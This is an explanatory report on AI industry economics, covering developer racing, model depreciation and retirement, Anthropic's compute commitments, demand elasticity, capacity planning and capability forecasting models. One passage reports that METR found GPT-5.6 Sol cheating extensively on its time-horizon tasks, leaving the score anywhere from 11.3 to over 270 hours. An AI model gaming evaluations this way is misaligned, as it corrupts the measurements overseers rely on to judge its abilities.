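A race can turn into a waiting game if the second firm can learn from the risk the first one takes. In one of Hoppe's models, nobody knows whether a technology is profitable until someone adopts it. The firms race if success is likely, but each prefers to let the other try first if it is unlikely enough. AI developers face this problem with untested methods, because a successful model shows rivals that the approach works, and rivals may be able to distill the model. Spending heavily on an established method to get a slightly better model is more likely to start a race.

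In Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube's model, firms race to launch if quality improves mainly with time. If each improvement requires a lot of spending, the firm that launches second can do better, which gives firms a reason to wait. AI research is expensive, but each firm in their model enters the market only once, whereas AI developers can launch one AI model now and a better one in two months.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Genesove (1999) found that American newspapers in the 1960s were less likely to adopt offset printing if their only local competitor had closed, which suggests that rivalry had encouraged adoption. A study of machine tools in Britain found little sign of such effects. Golder and Tellis examined 50 product markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed, while companies that entered later did better on average.

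### How one developer's investment devalues another's model

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, built a model of the AI industry in which a company's capability is worth something only in comparison with its rivals'. Each developer i has a capability Kᵢ and charges a price pᵢ. Its market share is:

shareᵢ = Kᵢ^θ × e^(−pᵢ) / (the same expression added up over all developers)

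The exponent θ describes how strongly customers prefer better models. In the paper, θ is set at 2.5 and there are assumed to be four developers. If all four are equally capable and charge the same price, each has 25% of the market. If one improves its capability by 10%, its share rises to 29.7% and the others fall to 23.4% each, so they lose about 6% of their customers even though their models haven't changed.

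Zhang and Zhang then derive an approximate rate at which a model loses value:

depreciation = δ₀ + δ₁ × frontier growth + δ₂ × gap behind the leader

They set δ₀, which covers wear on equipment and upkeep of code, at 8% a year. The second term applies even to a leader that stops investing, because the frontier keeps advancing. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. The third term penalizes developers that have fallen behind.

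In a simulation, one developer increases its investment by 50%. Its rivals' models then lose more than 40% of their value a year, up from about 23%, and within five years that developer has nearly the whole market. A developer that falls behind and then triples its research spending recovers only part of its market share.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They assume the frontier grows by 10% a year, far below the usual estimates of AI progress. Capability has no natural unit, so it isn't clear which growth rate to use in the formula. Using 3-fold annual growth, the common estimate for training efficiency, would make an idle leader's model lose value 25-fold a year, well outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

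The calibration is also inconsistent. With four developers and θ at 2.5, the derived formula makes δ₁ about 2.9, which implies that an idle leader's model loses about 37% a year. Zhang and Zhang say that their simulated 23% confirms the theory, but they get 23% from the formula by using 1.5 for δ₁. They report that the idle leader's market share falls from 25% to almost nothing in three years, but at 23% a year it would still be about 12%.

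Whether one company dominates depends on another assumption. In the simulations, a popular developer collects more data from its users, which improves its next model and attracts more users. The market tips toward a monopoly if the strength of this feedback exceeds about 1.5, and the researchers set it at 1.2. To test their conclusions, they varied four parameters by up to 20%, which raises the feedback to at most 1.44, still below the threshold. They did not estimate its strength from any company's data, so the simulations show what the assumptions imply, but not that the AI market works this way.

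### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

From GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 through GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI released seven main models to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The intervals between releases ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 65.

Anthropic's pace was similar. Its *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date it might retire each current model. For models with known release dates, such as Fable 5, that date is exactly a year after release. If the same holds for the Opus series, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between February and September 2026, an average of 57 days apart.

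These intervals are much shorter than a typical frontier training run. The companies may have had several runs going at once, or trained the same underlying model further for successive releases. OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is consistent with the second explanation.

We would expect companies in a race to release often, but a company without rivals might do the same if each new version cost little to make. Stronger evidence of a race would be companies moving launches forward in response to each other. OpenAI's shortest interval between releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, came around the time Google's Gemini 3 Pro was challenging its position. The timing fits a race, though one short interval could have other causes.

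Price changes show more directly how quickly models lost value. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its general release. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at $30 per million output tokens and cost $20 six weeks later. A month after that, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $10. A monopolist would have less reason to undercut its own model so soon, since many of the new model's customers would come from the old one. Lower production costs probably also contributed to the lower prices.

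OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview on February 27, 2025, describing it as its largest chat model yet. On April 14, unusually soon after the release, it announced that it would retire the model. Two days later, OpenAI released o3, which later scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Very large training runs carry this risk because a different method may overtake the model before it is ready.

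### Why developers retire models

Developers sell their models for much longer than the models stay at the frontier. The table uses the dates when developers shut down direct access to their models. Cloud companies that resell the models may follow different schedules.

| Model | Shutdown date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
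| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |

Anthropic seems to be retiring its models sooner than it used to. Part of the time a model remains on sale is a notice period, so that customers can test and switch to a replacement. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models but may give only two weeks for previews, while Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI announced GPT-5's shutdown ten months after releasing it, then had to keep it running for another six months.

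Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. A retired model may therefore still be profitable. Suppose a chip costs $4 an hour and earns $5 with an old model or $8 with a new one. The old model covers its costs, but the chip would earn $3 more an hour with the new one. When chips are scarce, a new release can lead a developer to retire an older model even if some customers would still pay for it.

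OpenAI has given different reasons for retiring models. In an email that a user posted on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, it told customers that shutting down older models would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI had also removed it in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had grown attached to the way it talked and didn't see a newer model with better scores as a substitute.

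## How do developers' forecasts determine how much computing capacity gets built?

Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so what it could sell in the fall of 2026 depended on its 2025 demand forecast, which was too low. The company has since committed $895.4 billion to computing through 2045, and it will owe most of that even if its new forecast proves too high.

### Orders for the next decade

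Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic links the rise to having bought capacity far in advance. Its compute costs followed the earlier plan while its sales grew well beyond it, so the ratio was high partly because the company's forecast had been too low.

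To serve customers it hadn't planned for, Anthropic bought computing on short contracts, which usually cost more per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this spending at $5.0 billion in one quarter. By comparison, all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

The table shows how far ahead some of the current orders reach.

| Supplier | Amount | When the capacity arrives | Can Anthropic cancel? |
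|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | In full by December 2026 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and other suppliers of its TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Anthropic placed many of these orders recently. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The $895.4 billion total, which includes chip deals, comes from the amended filing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. People who knew the company's plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and said it aimed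 to double that in 2027.

The cloud companies that supply Anthropic also order years ahead. Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in not-yet-started leases and other obligations, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in the two fiscal years ending in mid-2028 and then fall.

A forecast determines what a company orders, but the capacity may still arrive late. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. In upstate New York, the firm building a data center for Anthropic had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium. Anthropic wanted larger sites but now considers some as small as 50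 megawatts because it can get them sooner.

### Does greater efficiency reduce spending?

If developers need less computing for each answer, they might build fewer data centers, or cheaper answers might attract so many more requests that developers build more. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox. Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%.

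If e is constant, the quantity is k × P^(−e), where P is the price and k is a constant. Spending is price times quantity:

spending = k × P^(1−e)

When the price falls 13-fold in a year, Epoch AI's average rate for a fixed benchmark score, spending is multiplied by 13^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Quantity | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 times as much | Falls 54% |
| 1.0 | 13 times as much | No change |
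| 1.1 | 17 times as much | Rises 29% |
| 1.5 | 47 times as much | Rises 3.6-fold |
| 2.0 | 169 times as much | Rises 13-fold |

If the price falls only because each answer needs less computing, the same multiplier applies to the total amount of computing. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 13-fold gain in efficiency would increase that total by only 29%.

That elasticity is close to the 1.08 and 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated. They compared daily token sales across companies that served the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing the same model matters because better models tend to cost more and sell more. When they didn't adjust for the model, they estimated an elasticity of only 0.55.

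The estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Across that range, the effect of a 13-fold price fall could be anything from cutting spending by more than half to quadrupling it. The estimate is too high for the market as a whole, because a provider that cuts its price can take customers from another provider, which raises its own sales but not total use. Some of those customers didn't choose to switch, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to a cheaper provider.

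Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably don't raise total spending in the short run. They don't draw a conclusion about the long run, since a company may take months to decide how to use AI and won't redesign its business as soon as prices change.

### Why spending grew much faster

Actual spending has risen by far more than 29% a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. The formula would need an elasticity of about 2.0 to match the growth in Anthropic's revenue and 1.2 to match the growth in capital spending.

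Neither number is a good estimate of elasticity, because Anthropic took some of its business from competitors and capital spending pays for capacity that companies will use later. The formula also works only if customers are buying the same thing throughout. In 2023, no company could buy, at any price, an agent that completes a day's programming. When such agents appeared, people wanted more tokens at every price, which means the demand curve shifted.

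Customers who moved up to better models kept paying about the same per token and bought many more tokens, so they also weren't responding to a 13-fold price cut.

Better models alone don't clearly explain the growth either. Most major releases on OpenRouter didn't visibly raise total use above its existing trend. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, did seem to bring in new use, and xAI's inexpensive Grok Code Fast 1 was followed by an unusually large rise. Price evidently matters for some uses, perhaps more than the daily estimates suggest.

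Expected demand explains another part of the difference, especially in capital spending. In January 2026, the four companies planned to spend more than $640 billion that year, and by October their plans had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. A company building for the demand it expects in 2028 may spend heavily now even if its current customers respond very little to price.

### The argument over DeepSeek

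In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention with V3 and R1, models it had trained efficiently. V3 used about a tenth as much training compute as comparable models and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Many commentators predicted that AI companies would now need fewer chips.

Epoch AI argued the opposite in an essay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invoked the Jevons paradox, but Epoch AI didn't rely on it because it often fails. More efficient cars, for example, mostly just save fuel, although more efficient irrigation has often increased water use.

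The essay instead focuses on whether AI can replace other things that companies pay for, particularly labor. If it can, companies move money from wages to AI as AI gets cheaper, and AI's share of total spending rises. If AI only complements what people already do, companies need a limited amount of it and can keep the savings from lower prices.

The essay gives the performance effect as a further reason. Unlike distillation, DeepSeek's improvements to its network design should also help in much larger training runs, which makes those runs more worthwhile.

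The history of computing gives some support both to the view that spending rises as computation gets cheaper and to the view that it falls. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold after inflation. Spending on computers grew to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, but after the dot-com crash the share fell, to about 0.6% by the time of the essay. One possible explanation is that demand became saturated, since a person with one smartphone has little use for a second, however cheap it gets.

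Since the essay appeared, spending has risen as Epoch AI expected. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their planned spending for 2026 is nearly three times as large. On a smaller scale, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, yet its computing commitments continued to grow.

The commentators who expected chip demand to drop were wrong about these two years, but that doesn't prove that efficiency caused demand to rise. Investment might have grown even faster if each answer had still needed a lot of computing and people had wanted just as many answers. The argument that efficiency increased spending is stronger where it made a new product affordable, such as agents that use millions of tokens, but nobody has measured how much of the spending comes from such products.

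### How much to build when demand is uncertain

A developer doesn't know what demand will be when its capacity arrives, so it has to weigh the risk of building too little against the risk of building too much. Let Cu be the loss from each unit of capacity it lacks and Co the loss from each unit that sits idle. F(q) is the probability that demand will be no more than capacity q.

Adding one more unit saves Cu if demand turns out to be higher than q, and wastes Co if it doesn't. The developer should keep adding capacity until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

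Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q)

Rearranging gives the best level:

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If Cu is 2 and Co is 1, the developer should build enough capacity to meet demand in two-thirds of cases. It would expect idle chips more often than shortages.

The next table applies this rule to a developer whose median forecast is 10 gigawatts. In the middle column, the developer thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that demand will be between half and double that amount. In the last column, it gives the same chance to a range from a third to triple that amount.

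| Losses | Capacity to build, narrower range | Capacity to build, wider range |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage costs twice as much as idle capacity | 13.5 GW | 16 GW |
| Both cost the same | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Idle capacity costs twice as much as a shortage | 7.4 GW | 6.2 GW |
| Idle capacity costs nine times as much as a shortage | 4.1 GW | 2.4 GW |

More uncertainty leads a developer to build more capacity if shortages would cost it more than idle capacity, and less if the reverse is true.

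According to Anthropic's accounts, each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue, of which it kept about $4.50 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If an extra dollar of capacity would have earned as much, Cu is 4.5 and Co is at most 1, so Anthropic should build to roughly the 82nd percentile of forecast demand. If competition halves prices, Cu drops to about 1.8 and the target to the 64th percentile.

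These figures use average profits, and the next customer may be less profitable than the existing ones. A developer can use unsold capacity for training or research, which lowers Co. But chips lose value fast, so a year of idleness wastes more of a chip's useful life than of a building's. About 75% of Microsoft's recent capital spending went to short-lived equipment; a year earlier, half did.

### When revenue comes a year late

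The rule assumes that every idle unit costs the same, but a company that buys too many can run out of money. In February 2026, Amodei said this risk was why Anthropic wasn't spending even more. Its annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but he said the company would go bankrupt if it bought computing capacity on the assumption that this would continue and growth was only fivefold or came a year late (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

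The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* covers an interview in which Amodei gave the example of buying $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027. He said that even revenue of $800 billion would then ruin the company. Anthropic's revenue was around $10 billion in 2025, so it would reach $1 trillion after two more years of tenfold growth. It would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold each year, or $100 billion if the second tenfold increase came a year late.

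Amodei was confident that very powerful AI would arrive soon, but much less sure when it would earn money. An AI system might discover a cure for a disease, for example, but the developer would still have to wait for drug trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. A developer that forecasts capabilities correctly can therefore still misjudge when the revenue will arrive.

Amodei also thought some competitors hadn't understood this risk, and The Decoder took him to mean OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI had announced partnerships covering more than 30 gigawatts, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least ten. But two months before the interview, Amodei had described future needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. Anthropic was already making the opposite mistake of having too little compute, and it limited free use and raised some prices.

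Since then, the company has given more weight to the risk of building too little. In September, its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, called computing power the bottleneck for all of its progress. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus, which Reuters saw that month, that future demand would probably exceed supply. About 80% of the $518 billion it then expected to spend over a decade was non-cancelable or owed regardless of use. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that many large businesses still have only a few agents and basic uses that older models can handle, so they may not be ready to use the new capacity when it becomes available.

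Customers haven't made similar promises to Anthropic. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, or contracted sales it had yet to deliver. It has started offering lower prices to companies that commit to minimum spending for several years, which passes some of the forecasting risk to them.

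Growth has also slowed. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That is still fast, but at that rate revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, less than the fivefold growth that Amodei said would ruin a company that had built computing capacity for tenfold growth.

Anthropic hasn't made that bet. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year, while its revenue is about $67 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. The SpaceXAI deal accounts for about $37 billion of the annual cost, and Anthropic can end it in 2027. If it did, the other four would cost $66 billion a year, nearly equal to its current revenue. It would still have to pay for smaller deals, staff and other expenses.

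Anthropic can therefore survive a modest revenue shortfall, especially since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September. But it expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028 and has ordered capacity on that basis. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceXAI could do so before the replacement capacity is ready.

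### How shared forecasts can fulfil themselves

The semiconductor industry planned around a forecast for decades. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would continue to double every year. In 1975, he changed the rate to every two years. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that gave target dates for each new generation of chips and listed the problems engineers had to solve by then.

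The prediction came true partly because so many companies planned for it. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, design software and factories, usually from different companies. A lens maker has no buyers if it finishes two years early and loses its customers if it finishes late. The roadmap let each company invest on the assumption that the others would be ready at the same time. Chipmakers also treated its dates as a pace to beat, because they expected competitors to meet them.

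A small example shows how this works. Suppose a chipmaker and a data center company are each considering a $10 billion investment. Each gets back $14 billion if both invest, but a company that invests alone gets back only $5 billion. If each thinks the other will invest with probability p, then investing is worthwhile when:

14p + 5(1 − p) > 10

This is true if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If a respected forecast raises both companies' estimates from 50% to 60%, both invest and both make money. If it lowers them to 40%, neither invests and the pessimists appear to have been right, even though the technology is the same in both cases.

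AI companies' forecasts depend on each other through contracts. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $578 billion in customer orders by autumn 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, a German analysis of AI stocks. The backlog gives Amazon a good reason to build more capacity, but up to a fifth of it could depend on Anthropic's own forecast, because Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion. Investors who treat Amazon's orders, Anthropic's growth plans and Broadcom's chip sales as three separate signs of demand may be counting the same expectation three times.

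Shared forecasts do more to increase supply than to attract customers. Moore's law eventually ran into physical limits and rising costs, regardless of what the roadmaps specified. AI companies may run short of demand first. If they build twice as much capacity as customers want at current prices, they can still fill it by charging less. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, selling twice as many answers requires a 47% price cut and raises revenue by only about 6.5%. Cheap capacity could help customers find valuable new uses, but the owners might not earn enough to pay their lenders.

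### How financing can reverse the process

In the two-company example, suppose higher interest rates raise the cost of each investment from $10 billion to $11 billion. Each company now needs to be 67% confident in the other, and companies that were 60% confident stop building. Their suppliers see orders fall and become more cautious too, so a small change in borrowing costs can lead to a large drop in investment.

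AI companies have become more exposed to this because their spending has outgrown the cash from their businesses. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others used reserves or raised money.

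Investors have become less willing to reward the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

Some of Anthropic's financing gets more expensive if its revenue falls short. It can issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

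Suppliers also guarantee some of the debt. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. The guarantee makes lending safer for the banks, so they finance more capacity. But if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a major customer and owe the lenders money at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that such guarantees can concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

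In a PYMNTS survey of 180 technology executives at large US companies, conducted between May and July 2026, none intended to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to increase it. More recently, businesses have been trying to control costs by moving some work to cheaper models, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*. Both can be true, because a company can increase its total AI budget and still spend less on the models that Anthropic needs to sell.

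### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

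| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
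| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress) | About $65 billion |

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

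Todd, whose forecasts of test scores were too low, may have overestimated revenue, which pays for data centers. Todd forecast that frontier AI companies' revenue would total $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd's verdict. Four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by August 2026 had failed, including three by company leaders. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce.

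Five predictions are far too few to rank anyone, and a site that collects the loudest claims will include exaggerated ones. The scoring methods also differ. The Ledger marks a prediction as failed if it misses its deadline, even if it comes true soon afterward. Todd considers how far off the prediction was, and finds that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

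A delay of up to a year is a small error for someone trying to understand where AI is heading, but for a developer that has borrowed money to build capacity, it is the error Amodei said could cause bankruptcy. Company leaders' forecasts may therefore be the best available guide to what AI will be able to do and still be dangerous to use for scheduling construction.

An 18-month record also provides less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would, because ten forecasts that depend on the same trend are closer to one test than to ten. In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so nearly everyone who had expected a slowdown was wrong on many questions at once. If progress had slowed, the superforecasters might have had the better record with the same methods.

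Todd also wrote some of the forecasts in the comparison and describes several early ones as informal. The period included no recession or financial crisis, and capacity was scarce for much of it. The comparison therefore shows how forecasters did during a boom, but not whether they could have predicted its end.

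## How do formal models project the supply of AI capabilities?

Formal models of AI supply turn a forecast of spending into a forecast of effective compute, and then of capability. In one model, AI that can complete a month-long software task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if growth in OpenAI's computing slows after about 2028. That result assumes that a shortage of chips, rather than researchers, limits how fast developers find better methods. The assumption seems less reliable after 2026, when AI agents took on a noticeable share of the research.

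### From spending to capability

The models share four steps:

1. Spending multiplied by operations per dollar gives physical compute, C.
2. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, A.
3. A × C is effective compute.
4. A curve F, fitted to past models, converts effective compute into capability.

Company budgets and chip prices supply the first step, and benchmark records the last. The second step needs a theory of research. Many forecasters skip it and let A grow by a fixed factor, such as 3, every year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead use a standard economic equation for the growth of ideas:

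dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, the computing that researchers use to test ideas, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much additional experiments speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the pace of progress, and if it is 0.5, the pace rises by 41%. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

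g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

This rate can only stay constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × g_E = β × g_A. In the long run, therefore:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Here g is a continuous growth rate, so 4-fold growth a year means g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. According to this equation, efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.

Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. Then λ/β is ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.79. If compute growth slows to 2-fold a year, efficiency growth eventually slows to e^(0.79 × ln 2) ≈ 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows about 3.5-fold a year, down from 12-fold. A forecaster who kept efficiency growth at 3-fold would have predicted 6-fold growth in effective compute.

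The change takes time because researchers can still find good ideas at the old level of difficulty. If λ is 1, efficiency would improve 2.4-fold in the first year of the slowdown and 2.0-fold in the second.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimate that the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.454, so halving the exponential growth rate of effective compute also halves that of the horizon. In the example above, the horizon would double every 7.4 months if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, and every 14.7 months if it grew 3.5-fold.

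The exponent comes from two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. One slope fitted both families quite well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how each model's compute was divided between model size and training data removed part of the leveling off. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

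For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumed that chips would keep improving at their past rate. On that path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows. The results, which they call mainly illustrative, were:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
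| One-month tasks, completed half the time | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If the leveling off in the largest models is real, the first delay in the table grows from two years to seven.

The basic version leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. With their framework, they also estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. That agrees with the usual figure of about 3-fold, but the 95% interval is 2-fold to 37-fold.

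### How the data have aged

The derivation starts from the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. A constant rate no longer fits time horizons well. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that growth in its own capability index had sped up by 90% in April 2024. METR later added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the revised growth rate at about tenfold a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven.

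With an exponent of 0.454, tenfold growth in the horizon each year would take roughly 160-fold annual growth in effective compute. If physical compute grew 4-fold, efficiency would have had to grow 40-fold. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning changed the curve, so that the same increase in effective compute now extends the horizon further. An exponent estimated from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 couldn't reflect that change.

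The measurements have also become very uncertain. When Whitfill and colleagues published their projections, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the figure was 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. About seven months later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found so much cheating that it couldn't settle on a number. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it drops those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

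The old trend predicts about 9.6 hours for that date, so the strictest count is only slightly ahead of it. The most generous count is longer than a working month, which the old trend predicts for 2029. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

Performance on real work appears to lag behind the benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that the horizon for real tasks is much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that at 80% reliability it grew far more slowly between June and October. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

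The projected slowdown hasn't been tested because it isn't due until about 2028. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

Whitfill and colleagues take the spending path as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, spending depends on what AI is expected to contribute. It has three connected modules:

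- The AI development module converts investment into effective compute. Money can go to chips, factories and data centers, or to research on better hardware and software.
- The automation module converts effective compute into work. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module calculates output from AI, human labor and other capital. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in more AI.

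The last step creates a feedback loop. If AI automates more work, the economy produces more, which leaves more to spend on chips and research. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no such loop.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary social planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid assuming how AI companies compete. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows how much effective compute it will take to automate each further task.

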